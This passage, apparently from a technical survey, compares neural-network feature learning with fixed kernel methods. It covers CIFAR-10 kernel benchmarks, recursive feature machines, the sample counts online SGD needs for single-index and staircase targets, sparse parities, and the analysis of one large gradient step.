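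These sample counts ignore constants, and ten directions are few for a theorem about large dimensions. Still, a tenfold increase in the variance of ten directions cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of a thousand, without any change to the target or the learning method. Once r² exceeds d/d₀, further increases don't help, because the kernel still has to learn a general function of d₀ variables. In the theory, the exponent changes only if r grows as a power of d, so with a signal variance two or three times the rest, the kernel needs essentially as many samples as it would if all directions had equal variance.

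Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that images resemble the favourable case. Most of the variation in a natural image lies in its low spatial frequencies (broad areas of light and dark rather than fine texture), and the label also depends mainly on them. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of clothing with 784 pixels each, by adding noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images. This makes the inputs vary more evenly in all directions without changing the low frequencies. On the original images, a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden units, an NTK model of the same width, a random feature model with a matching number of parameters and the corresponding kernel methods were about equally accurate. As the noise increased, all the fixed-feature methods lost accuracy rapidly, while the trained network lost much less.

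The experiment supports the mechanism more than the formula. As Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge, the useful structure in images is probably not a fixed linear subspace, so nobody can measure d₀ and r² from a dataset and compute the gap. But the experiment does mean that a lower bound for evenly spread inputs, such as the count of 10⁹ for the running example, cannot be applied to real data without first checking how the inputs vary.

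## Fixed kernels against trained networks on real data, 2019–2026

The lower bounds don't determine how much worse fixed features do on images, because images don't vary evenly in all directions. Researchers have had to measure it. The most direct measurement compares a finite network, with every weight trained, to a linear predictor that uses the kernel of the same architecture at infinite width and is fitted to the same training images. Most of these comparisons date from 2019 to 2023 and use image classifiers far smaller than current models, so the accuracies below are historical and don't carry over to language models.

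### Convolutional kernels on CIFAR-10

The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 colour pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The best networks for such images were convolutional, meaning that each hidden unit responds to a small patch and units at different positions share weights. Many also use pooling, which averages each feature over all positions before the output layer.

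Convolutional networks have a tangent kernel too, but it takes a lot of computation, because pooling requires comparing every position in one image with every position in the other. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient exact algorithm, which works layer by layer. The paper compared the kernels with networks that had 1,024 channels, the convolutional counterpart of width. To keep the comparison fair, the networks were trained without data augmentation, batch normalization or weight decay. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

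| Layers | Kernel, no pooling | Network, no pooling | Kernel, pooling | Network, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| 4 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 75.9 | 80.9 |
| 6 | 66.0 | 64.1 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| 11 | 65.9 | 69.5 | 77.4 | 82.9 |
| 21 | 64.1 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 83.3 |

Without pooling, the kernel is more accurate at small depths and the network at large ones. The three-layer network without pooling never fitted its training data completely, so the first row is a weak comparison. With pooling and at least four layers, the network is more accurate by five to seven points. At 11 layers, pooling adds 11.5 points to the kernel's accuracy, about twice the gap between the pooled kernel and the pooled network. Pooling, an architectural choice that involves no learning, therefore mattered more here than training the features.

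*Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explained why pooling helps a kernel so much. If shifted images wrap around at the edges, a kernel with pooling makes the same predictions as the kernel without pooling would after training on every shifted copy of every image. With 1,024 possible shifts, pooling has the same effect as training on 51 million images, far too many for an exact kernel computation. But large shifts produce unrealistic images with the object cut in two, so Li and colleagues averaged only over shifts of up to c pixels in each direction.

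Their best results came from the random-feature kernel. With eight convolutional layers, it reached 65.5% accuracy without averaging, 77.9% with full pooling and 80.8% with c = 16. Adding mirror images raised that to 82.2%. Finally, they used 2,048 random 5 × 5 patches from the training images as the filters of an extra first layer. This raised accuracy to 88.9%, the level of AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning famous in 2012. The filters depend on the training images but not on their labels, so this is still a fixed-feature model.

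### Which training choices separate the two

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, changed the training of the finite networks one element at a time. They started with a small constant learning rate and no regularization, the setting in which a wide network should behave most like its kernel. They used a fully connected architecture with three layers of width 2,048 and two eight-layer convolutional architectures with 512 channels, one with pooling and one without.

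In this base setting, the kernels beat the fully connected networks and the convolutional networks without pooling, but lost to those with pooling. Much of the kernels' advantage came from averaging out the effect of random initialization. A finite network's predictions still depend on its random initial weights after training, which adds error, while the infinite-width kernel's predictions don't. When Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of several fully connected networks, the average only matched the kernel. Averages of convolutional networks with pooling clearly beat the best kernels. Training the features therefore helped the convolutional networks with pooling considerably, but gave the fully connected networks no advantage over the kernel.

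Two ordinary training choices moved the networks away from their kernels. A larger learning rate raised accuracy by one or two points for most architectures, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, added about as much. For convolutional networks without pooling, weight decay combined with early stopping added 10 to 15 points and put them ahead of their kernels. Theories of the lazy regime usually assume a small learning rate and no weight decay, so they leave out some of the settings that make networks accurate in practice.

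The random-feature kernel also usually beat the tangent kernel. With augmented data, it scored 62.4% against 61.5% for the fully connected architecture, and 84.8% against 83.7% for the convolutional one with pooling. The theorem that favours the NTK model over random features doesn't apply here, because it concerns networks of limited width. At finite width, fixed features can do much worse than either kernel. The first-order expansion of a pooling network reached only about 70% test accuracy after more than ten million training steps, because some of its components learn extremely slowly.

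### Kernels with millions of examples

Networks routinely train on randomly shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of each image. Before 2023 this was hardly practical for kernels, because the table of similarities became too large. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the computation over many machines and reached five million examples, with a table of about 100 terabytes. On CIFAR-10 they trained kernels on 20 altered copies of each image, one million in all. The next table compares these kernels with networks from earlier papers that also used augmentation, though not exactly the same kind.

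| Architecture | Kernel accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Myrtle (ten-layer convolutional, with pooling) | 91.2% | 96.0% |

With augmentation, the network leads in every row, including the fully connected one, where the kernel was ahead without it. The Myrtle kernel's 91.2% accuracy was a record for a kernel method, but its error rate was more than twice the trained network's (8.8% against 4.0%).

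On other data, the kernels beat some trained networks. On Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy, while a ResNet-18 and a ConvMixer trained without augmentation reached 43.1% and 45.4%. On the task of predicting the biological activity of molecules from 350,000 examples, a kernel built from a simple graph network scored an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for comparable trained graph networks and 0.301 for the best method at the time. On a protein-design benchmark, a convolutional kernel beat the best reported method on three of six tasks.

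### A gap in accuracy and a gap in the exponent

All of these figures compare two methods at one sample size, so we can't tell much from them about how many more samples the worse method needs. Suppose test error falls as a power of the number of samples, L(n) ≈ A·n^(−β). If a kernel and a network have the same exponent β but different constants A, the kernel needs a fixed multiple of the network's samples to reach any given error. If the kernel has the smaller exponent, that multiple grows without limit as the target error falls. A gap of five points at 50,000 images is compatible with either case.

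Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the power-law exponents at which error falls as the number of training images grows. They needed more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so they used the dogs and horses from CIFAR-5m, a set of several million similar images produced by a generative model. The exponent was 0.307 for a Myrtle network with 64 channels in its first layer, 0.213 for its infinite-width tangent kernel, and 0.185 for the finite network's tangent kernel at initialization. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as many images for the network, 26 times as many for the infinite kernel and 42 times as many for the finite one. To match a network trained on n images, the infinite kernel needs a number of images that grows like n^1.44.

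The gap persisted when the width and learning rate changed. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of about 0.28. A learning rate three times higher gave 0.333, and one ten times lower gave 0.262. Since the network must turn into its kernel at infinite width, extra width should eventually increase its error. With 4,000 training images, Vyas and colleagues found that the network's error first fell as they widened it and then rose towards the kernel's. The exponents come from fits to one two-class task on generated images, so their precise values may not hold for other image data. A second task, on house-number digits, gave the same qualitative picture.

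The lower bounds concern rates of this kind and leave out constant factors, so they can't predict whether a kernel will trail a network by two percentage points or ten at 50,000 images. They don't directly predict the measured exponents either, because the degree-ℓ theorem describes how the number of samples needed grows with the input dimension d, which is fixed for any one dataset. The eigenvalue formula for fixed-feature models links the theory to these exponents. If a kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients both follow power laws, the formula gives an error that falls as a power of n, with an exponent that depends on how well the kernel suits the target. Adlam and colleagues found such power laws over four to five orders of magnitude in n, with larger exponents for convolutional kernels than for fully connected ones. A steeper curve therefore doesn't by itself prove feature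 learning. Separating the effect of training from that of architecture requires comparing a network with its own kernel.

The sample size at which a network's error diverges from its kernel's depends heavily on the data. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared networks with their tangent kernels on two artificial targets and on CIFAR-10. One target was a sum of eight products of bits in 30 dimensions, and the other was a polynomial of degree five in three hidden directions of a 20-dimensional space. On both, the network's error fell to a small fraction of the kernel's after about 1,000 samples. On CIFAR-10, the errors of a Wide ResNet (a broad residual network) and its kernel stayed close until about 10,000 images. Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to the kernel's eigenvalues, because the image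 labels lie mostly in components that the kernel learns early, while much of the first artificial target lies in components it learns late.

### Putting learned features into a kernel

A trained network differs from its initial kernel in both its features and its nonlinear training path. To isolate the effect of the features, Vyas and colleagues took the tangent kernel at the trained weights, discarded the network's predictions, and had the kernel learn the labels from the start. When the network and the kernel used the same n images, the kernel's accuracy was very close to the network's. Using fresh images for the kernel gave nearly the same result. In this experiment, the change in features accounts for essentially all of the network's advantage over the initial kernel.

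The features also kept improving with data. The error of a kernel trained on a fixed set of 500 images fell steadily as the network supplying its features trained on more images, up to about a million. A kernel frozen after the network had seen 16,000 or 64,000 images had an exponent of only about 0.1. No single set of learned features reproduced the network's learning curve.

The recursive feature machine dispenses with the network altogether. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues described it in 2024 in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*. It puts a d × d matrix M into an ordinary kernel and learns that matrix from the gradients of the kernel's own predictions. One version goes as follows:

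1. Set M to the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression to the training data with the kernel K_M(x, x′) = g(⟨x, Mx′⟩/d), where g is a fixed function such as the exponential. Call the resulting predictor f̂.
3. At each training input xᵢ, compute the gradient ∇f̂(xᵢ), which lists how strongly the prediction responds to each input coordinate. Average the matrices ∇f̂(xᵢ)∇f̂(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training inputs. The result is the average gradient outer product.
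4. Add a small multiple η of the identity, so that no direction disappears entirely, and rescale the matrix so that its diagonal sums to d. Use it as the new M and return to step 2.

Using K_M is the same as applying the original kernel to the transformed inputs M^(1/2)x. Each round therefore stretches the input space along the directions that most affected the last predictor's output. The transformed inputs then vary mostly in the relevant directions, a property that the spiked covariates model assumes the data already have. Every fit is an ordinary kernel regression, and features are learned only through the updates to M.

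A function of a few directions changes only along those directions, so its gradients can be used to find them. In the running example, the gradient of He₃(⟨w*, x⟩) is 3He₂(⟨w*, x⟩)w*, so the average gradient outer product of the target is 9·E[He₂²]·w*w*ᵀ = 18w*w*ᵀ. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is w*. The algorithm has no access to the target's gradients, so it uses those of a fitted predictor, and that predictor may be poor.

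Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved that a kernel fit can recover the directions its target depends on even when it predicts the target poorly. The inputs are uniformly random strings of d values, each +1 or −1, and the target is a polynomial of fixed degree in r hidden directions. With n = d^(p+δ) samples, where p is a whole number and δ is between 0 and 1, the first kernel fit learns only the part of the target up to degree p. If this low-degree part varies along all r directions and no single input coordinate dominates them, the r leading eigenvectors of the fit's average gradient outer product span the hidden directions, up to an error that vanishes as d grows.

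One of the simulated targets is y = He₁(z) + He₄(z)/√24, where z = ⟨w*, x⟩ and each term contributes half of the variance. At d = 1,000 and n = d^(3/2), or about 32,000 samples, the first fit learns only the linear term. But its gradients point along w*, and once w* is known, only a function of one variable remains to learn. An ordinary kernel method needs on the order of d⁴ samples, or 10¹², to learn the second term. The theorem gives no such saving for the running example, because He₃ has no lower-degree part to reveal the direction. The guarantee therefore begins only above d³ samples, where the kernel can already predict the labels.

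Zhu and colleagues prove that, after the first fit, the first update of M stretches the relevant directions relative to all others by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η), where κ measures how strongly the low-degree part varies along its weakest direction. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the second fit then needs fewer samples. Their simulations in 100 dimensions support the conjecture. The first fit found the directions while its test error was still large, and both the directions and the predictions improved over the next five rounds. The improvement must come from M, because the function g and the fitting method stay the same throughout.

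### When learned features don't help

Feature learning can also make predictions worse. Leonardo Petrini and colleagues described such cases in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022). A network that learns features tends to rely on a few of them. This helps if the target depends on a few directions, but if the target varies smoothly in every direction, a few sharp features give a rougher function than a fixed kernel would, and a larger error. They propose this as a reason why fully connected networks often do worse than their kernels on images. The randomness of the initial weights may be a second cause, since Lee and colleagues removed the deficit on CIFAR-10 by averaging over several networks.

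Göring and colleagues question whether the usual measures of feature learning have much to do with accuracy. Most of these measures track how far a network's features move during training. They calculated several of them for networks trained on correct labels and for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which leave nothing to generalize. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel changed by similar amounts in both cases. On the sum of bit products, the kernel changed more with correct labels, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference and hardly changed the test error. A measure of how many of the last hidden layer's main components make up the learned function didn't separate correct from shuffled labels either.

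A network also has to change its features to memorize random labels, so the experiment shows that a large change is not sufficient for good predictions. It doesn't show that the change is irrelevant when a network beats its kernel, and one of the paper's own checks suggests that it is relevant. A modified last-layer measure, which counts the components needed for the true target instead of the learned function, followed the test error closely. This version can't serve as a practical diagnostic because it requires knowing the target. Like the results with transplanted features, though, it indicates that good predictions depend on whether the features move towards the target, not on how far they move.

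## Learning directions from a stream of fresh samples, 2020–2023

A trained network improves on a fixed kernel only if gradient descent finds useful features, and finding them also takes samples. Theorists first counted these samples in a simple setting with one hidden direction w* and one neuron, whose weight vector w has to turn towards w*. The neuron is trained by online SGD, which uses each example for only one update, so the number of steps equals the number of samples.

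### The overlap and the information exponent

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) analysed this setting in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is g(⟨w*, x⟩), and the model is g(⟨w, x⟩), with the same function g. Each step takes one fresh example, moves w slightly against the gradient of the squared error on it, and then rescales w to length one.

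A single number, the overlap m = ⟨w, w*⟩, measures progress. A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d, positive or negative. Weak recovery means that m reaches some constant that does not shrink as d grows, and the chance that a random vector already has such an overlap is exponentially small in d. By the formula for Hermite polynomials in two directions, the average loss depends on w only through m:

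E[(g(⟨w, x⟩) − g(⟨w*, x⟩))²] = 2 Σⱼ j! cⱼ² (1 − mʲ).

For the running example this is 12(1 − m³), with slope −36m². At a random start in 1,000 dimensions, m² is about 0.001, so the slope is about a thousandth of its value near m = 1. In general, the lowest power of m dominates when m is small. Its degree k is the information exponent, the lowest positive degree in the Hermite expansion of g. The average gradient increases the overlap at a rate of order m^(k−1).

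| Information exponent k | Examples of g(z) | Samples for online SGD, without constants | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, sigmoid, z³ | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | d log d | 7,000 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | He₄(z) | d³ | 1,000,000,000 |

The plain cube z³ has exponent 1 because of its linear part, so subtracting 3z raises the count from d to d².

### Why the count is d^(k−1)

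Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give a short derivation that compares the signal in each gradient with its noise. Leaving out constants that depend only on g, it goes as follows:

1. The gradient from one example has d coordinates of roughly constant size, so its squared length is about d. Almost all of it is noise. Its component along w* has an average of only s = m^(k−1).
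2. A step of size η raises the overlap by ηs on average. The noise also lengthens w, and rescaling w to length one then lowers the overlap by about η²dm/2.
3. The best step size is η = s/(dm). It leaves a net gain of s²/(2dm), or m^(2k−3)/(2d), per example.

For k = 1, the gain is 1/(2dm), so m² grows by about 1/d per example and reaches a constant after order d examples. For k = 2, the gain is proportional to m, so the overlap grows exponentially and takes order d log d examples to go from 1/√d to a constant. For larger k, the early steps use most of the examples, and the total number needed is of order d·m₀^(−2(k−2)), where m₀ is the initial overlap. With m₀ = 1/√d, this is d^(k−1).

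In the running example, raising the overlap from m to nearly one takes an estimated d/m² − d examples, which is about a million when m is 0.032. Half of these are needed to raise the overlap from 0.032 to 0.045, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 takes only about 3,000.

The theorems of Ben Arous and colleagues confirm these counts up to logarithmic factors. The overlap converges to one with somewhat more samples than the table lists, and stays near zero for the whole run with far fewer. For k of at least three, this lower bound assumes small steps. For larger steps of bounded size, the same argument rules out only sample counts below d^(k/2). Ben Arous and colleagues also simulated the running example in 3,000 dimensions with 90 million samples, ten times d². The runs used almost all of their samples to reach a noticeable overlap. Runs that started from an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly for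 both g = z³ − 3z and g = z².

The theorems assume that the overlap starts positive and that the model uses the correct function g. A random start gives a negative overlap half the time, and when k is odd, SGD then moves the overlap up towards zero and stalls there. If the model uses a different activation function, the pull from each degree is proportional to the product of the two functions' coefficients at that degree. A ReLU neuron without offset has no He₃ component, so in the running example its average gradient contains no pull towards w*, regardless of the number of samples.

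For the running example, online SGD needs d² samples and a kernel method needs d³, so at d = 1,000 online SGD needs a thousandth as many. The difference can be much larger for targets that mix degrees, because the kernel's sample count depends on the highest degree it has to learn, while the count for online SGD depends on the lowest degree present. The target He₁(z) + He₄(z)/√24 from the previous section requires order d⁴ samples with the kernel and order d with online SGD.

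### Smoothing the loss

The slow start is partly due to the algorithm. Damian and colleagues replace the loss at w with its average over the points w + λz, rescaled to length one, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. They then run online SGD on this smoothed loss. They set λ as large as d^(1/4), or about 5.6 in 1,000 dimensions, so the average covers points far from w.

The running example shows why this helps. Before rescaling, the overlap of w + λz with w* is m + λu, where u is the overlap of z with w*, a random number of size 1/√d with mean zero. The average of its cube is about

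m³ + 3mλ²/d.

Smoothing adds a term linear in m, whose slope, 3λ²/d, does not vanish as m goes to zero. At m = 1/√d, this slope is λ² times the slope of m³. The rescaling shrinks signal and noise by the same factor, so at the start the pull towards w* is about √d, or 32, times stronger relative to the noise than without smoothing. Once m exceeds d^(−1/4), smoothing no longer makes a difference.

In their theorem, the sample count for a final loss of ε is d^(k−1)·λ^(4−2k) + d/ε, up to logarithms. With the largest λ, the first term becomes d^(k/2). For the running example this is d^(3/2), or about 32,000 samples instead of a million. In simulations with k = 3, 4 and 5 and up to 8,192 dimensions, the measured count grew as a power of d with an exponent close to k/2. Like the earlier theorems, this one assumes that the learner knows g and starts with a positive overlap.

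With very large λ, the method amounts to computing one average. For the running example, up to scale, it is the average of

y(‖x‖² − d − 2)x

over the samples, whose expected value is 6w*. Each term has a length of order d, so a good estimate of w* takes order d² samples. With only d^(3/2) samples the average still has an overlap of about d^(−1/4), or 0.18, and ordinary gradient descent can continue from there with order d^(3/2) samples. Damian and colleagues conjecture that SGD on small batches has a similar smoothing effect when the learning rate and batch size are right, but they do not prove it.

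The exponent k/2 is also a limit for a large class of methods. A correlational statistical query algorithm accesses the data only through approximate averages of y·h(x), for functions h that it selects. Gradient descent on squared error has this form when it uses averaged gradients, since the label enters the gradient only through such products. Damian and colleagues prove that any such algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages accurate to about d^(−k/4). An average over n samples has error of about 1/√n, which suggests that n must be at least of order d^(k/2). This conversion from accuracy to sample size is heuristic. The bound also does not cover methods that transform the labels or reuse samples, for which the generative exponent replaces k.

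### Staircases

When a target has several terms, the easy ones can help with the hard ones. Let the input be d random bits, each +1 or −1, and compare two targets:

y = x₁x₂x₃ and y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Both targets depend on three bits, and the learner is not told which three. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, prove that any linear method on fixed features needs order d³ samples to learn either target. A two-layer network trained by SGD in the mean-field regime learns the second target from order d samples but cannot learn the first from that many.

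The early training of one hidden unit σ(⟨w, x⟩) shows the difference. Suppose its weights start near zero. As long as the network's output is small, wᵢ changes at a rate proportional to E[y xᵢ σ′(⟨w, x⟩)]. Expanding σ′ in powers of ⟨w, x⟩ and keeping the first term with a nonzero average gives, for the staircase:

- The product y·x₁ contains the constant 1, because x₁² = 1. So w₁ grows at a constant rate, in proportion to the training time t.
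- The product y·x₂ contains x₁, and the average of x₁⟨w, x⟩ is w₁. So w₂ grows at a rate proportional to w₁, which makes it proportional to t².
- The product y·x₃ contains x₁x₂, and the average of x₁x₂⟨w, x⟩² is 2w₁w₂. So w₃ grows at a rate proportional to w₁w₂, which makes it proportional to t⁴.

For x₁x₂x₃ alone, the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ change at rates proportional to w₂w₃, w₁w₃ and w₁w₂. If all three weights are zero, none of them ever moves. In practice they start at about 1/√d, so the rates are of order 1/d, or 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions, and for a long time the noise from single examples is much larger. The term x₁ moves w₁ at a rate that does not depend on the other weights, and once w₁ has grown, the term x₁x₂ moves w₂.

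Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general condition. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not, because its second term adds two variables at once. In that case, w₂ and w₃ can grow only if at least one is already nonzero. The property is necessary for learning from order d samples in this regime, and sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. For example, swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ unchanged, so w₃ and w₄ grow identically in every hidden unit, and the network cannot distinguish x₁x₃ from x₁x₄.

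The idea goes back to *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021). The paper proved that a less standard training method, which updates individual weights layer by layer, learns such targets in polynomial time.

### Leaps and plateaus

Targets without the property can still be learned from more samples. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) relate the number of samples to a target's leap, L. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that, apart from degenerate cases, online SGD on a fully connected network needs d^(L−1) samples, or d if L is 1, up to logarithmic factors. The table applies this to three targets of degree six.

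| Target | Leap | Kernel methods | Online SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d⁶ | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d⁶ | d |

For Gaussian inputs, a factor Heₖ in a new variable counts as k new variables, so the leap of a single Heₖ equals its information exponent. Unlike the information exponent, which describes only the start of training, the leap covers every stage.

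Each leap shows up in the training curve as a plateau. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 hidden units on 100 bits, with a target whose four terms were products of the first one, five, nine and fourteen bits. The error fell in four stages. The first took roughly d steps, the next two, each with a leap of four, took about d³, and the last, with a leap of five, took about d⁴. They also trained a five-layer residual network on Gaussian inputs in 500 dimensions. It got stuck on a plateau when the target was He₃(x₁), but not when it was He₁(x₁) + He₃(x₁).

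Their proofs cover less than the conjecture. They apply to certain sums of nested products on Gaussian inputs, with a training procedure that fits the first layer before the second and keeps the first-layer weights within bounds. These targets include He₃(x₁), the running example when w* points along a coordinate axis. Training does not require knowledge of g, and a network whose width does not grow with d learns this target from about d² samples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem also shows that if the first stage stops early by more than a logarithmic factor, a narrow network's hidden units are no better than random ones, and no choice of output weights beats a constant predictor by more than a negligible amount.

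### Sparse parities

A parity of k out of d uniformly random bits is a single term of degree k, so its leap is k. The exponential advantage that Daniely and Malach proved for parities relied on inputs that made each relevant bit correlate with the label. With uniform inputs, different parities are uncorrelated, so a guess that includes k − 1 of the k relevant bits correlates with the label no better than a guess that includes none.

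The difficulty is computational. About k log d samples are enough to determine the subset, and without label noise Gaussian elimination finds it in polynomial time. But a statistical query algorithm needs on the order of dᵏ queries if each answer has a constant error, and researchers believe that with noisy labels every algorithm needs d to a power proportional to k. If the leap conjecture holds, online SGD is close to this limit, because it takes d^(k−1) steps and updates d weights at each step, which is about dᵏ operations per hidden unit.

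In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary networks get near the limit. They trained 15 configurations, from two-layer ReLU networks to a single neuron with a sine activation, on parities of k bits among d, with k from 2 to 4 and d equal to 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random trials. The number of steps grew roughly as d to a power proportional to k. The exponent was higher on larger problems, so the experiments do not establish the growth rate for large d.

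In most runs the error stayed at chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject random search by SGD as the explanation. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million trials did. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and little on which examples the network saw. The largest change in any weight also kept growing during the plateau, even though the error did not move.

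They attribute this steady progress to a difference in the average gradient between the relevant bits and the others. For a ReLU unit with all weights equal to one and an even k, the gradient is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) at the relevant bits and smaller by a factor of about d at the others. Detecting this difference takes about d^(k−1) samples. Their full theorem for two-layer ReLU networks uses batches of order dᵏ log d, large enough for one step to reveal the relevant bits. This is no improvement on the number of samples a kernel method needs, which is of order dᵏ for a parity of k bits.

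The theorem shows that a network can be far smaller than a fixed-feature model. With 30 bits and k = 4 there are 27,405 possible parities, and any fixed-feature model that fits them all well needs on the order of that many features unless its weights are large. Networks with ten ReLU units, or about 300 parameters, learned these parities.

### Freezing only the biases

The training procedure that Abbe and colleagues analyse keeps the biases (the offsets bⱼ) at their random initial values throughout. Bietti, Bruna and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks*, make such freezing the centre of their design. Their network is

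f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ cⱼ σ(εⱼ⟨w, x⟩ − bⱼ),

where σ is the ReLU. The biases bⱼ and signs εⱼ are random and frozen. The output weights cⱼ and a single direction w, which all N units share, are trained.

For any fixed w, this is a random feature model of the single variable ⟨w, x⟩, used to fit the unknown function g. The number of units it needs depends on the smoothness of g and the strength of the penalty on the output weights, but not on d. Bietti and colleagues prove that the average loss has no misleading minima and that its gradient vanishes only where w is parallel or perpendicular to w*. Their method runs gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on a fixed set of samples, training first w alone and then w and the output weights together. It recovers the direction from about dᵏ samples when the information exponent k is at least three. For k = 1 and k = 2, it needs about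 d² and d^(5/2) samples, or d and d² with a smooth activation function.

They call dᵏ near-optimal because small-step online SGD needs d^(k−1) samples, which is smaller by a factor of d. For k = 3, however, dᵏ is d³, the same number of samples a kernel method needs for a purely cubic target. The theorem also requires g to have a bounded slope, which excludes the running example. The network has an advantage over kernels on targets with a low information exponent and substantial high-degree parts, because the number of samples a kernel needs keeps rising with the degree, while the number this network needs does not.

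The extra factor of d arises because the proof requires the gradient on the fixed dataset to match the average gradient in every direction w at once. The two match to within about √(d/n). The pull at a random start is only d^(−(k−1)/2), so the error falls below it when n exceeds dᵏ. The frozen biases don't cause the extra factor, since Abbe and colleagues also freeze them and still reach d^(k−1) with fresh samples for He₃(x₁) and similar targets.

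Freezing the biases adds little to the number of samples needed, because the random features only have to fit a function of one variable. There is one cubic Hermite polynomial in one variable, compared with the 167 million cubic functions that a model with frozen directions must fit at d = 1,000. Once w has turned towards w*, Bietti and colleagues can refit the output weights on a second set of samples, and the number of samples needed to learn g at this stage does not depend on d.

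## What one or two large gradient steps change, 2022–2026

Online SGD finds a hidden direction through a very large number of small steps. From 2022, several groups studied the opposite extreme, in which the first layer of a wide network takes a single large step. The protocol has three stages:

1. Draw the first-layer weights wⱼ and the output weights aⱼ at random, with the aⱼ small enough that the network's output starts near zero.
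2. Hold the aⱼ fixed and take one step of size η on all the wⱼ, along the average gradient over n samples.
3. Freeze the new wⱼ and fit the output weights by ridge regression, usually on fresh samples.

With η = 0 this is the random feature model, so any difference in test error comes from the one gradient step. Because the third stage freezes the first layer again, much of the exact theory of random features still applies. Most analyses let the number of samples n, the dimension d and the width N grow in proportion. In this regime a random feature model learns only the linear part of the target, which provides a clear baseline for measuring what the trained step adds.

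### Why the first gradient has rank one

Since the output starts near zero, the errors are simply the labels. Up to a constant, unit j therefore moves along

aⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ.

Split σ′ into its average c₁ = E[σ′(z)] over a standard Gaussian z and a remainder with mean zero. The average contributes c₁aⱼβ, where

β = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The vector β is the same for every unit, so all units move along one line, each in proportion to its own aⱼ. The matrix of these moves has rank one because its rows are all multiples of β. The remainder of the gradient differs from unit to unit and mostly cancels. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) proved in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that the remainder's largest singular value (the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length one) is smaller than that of the whole gradient by a factor of about √n, up to logarithms.

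Statisticians have long used β as an estimator in its own right. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace it to work from 1982. For a single-index target y = g(⟨w*, x⟩) with Gaussian inputs, integration by parts gives

E[yx] = E[g′(z)] w*,

and E[g′(z)] is the target's linear Hermite coefficient, written c₁* here. On average, β thus points along w* whenever the target has a linear part. Each term yᵢxᵢ has a squared length of about d·E[y²], so averaging n of them leaves noise of squared length E[y²]·d/n. The cosine of the angle between β and w* is therefore about

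|c₁*| / √(c₁*² + E[y²]·d/n).

For a ReLU target with its mean subtracted, this is 0.65 when n = d and 0.94 when n = 10d. For the running example, c₁* is zero and β is entirely noise.

### How large the step has to be

After the step, unit j receives the input ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + ηc₁aⱼ⟨β, x⟩. The first term has order one, and the second has order η/√N because the aⱼ have order 1/√N. Ba and colleagues compared a small step, where η has order one, with a large step, where η has order √N.

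A small step changes each unit's input by only about 3% at N = 1,000. Because the change has the same direction in every unit, it can still stand out in the weight matrix as a spike, a singular value separate from all the others. Without label noise, this happens when

c₁η √(c₁*² + E[y²]·d/n) > (N/d)^(1/4).

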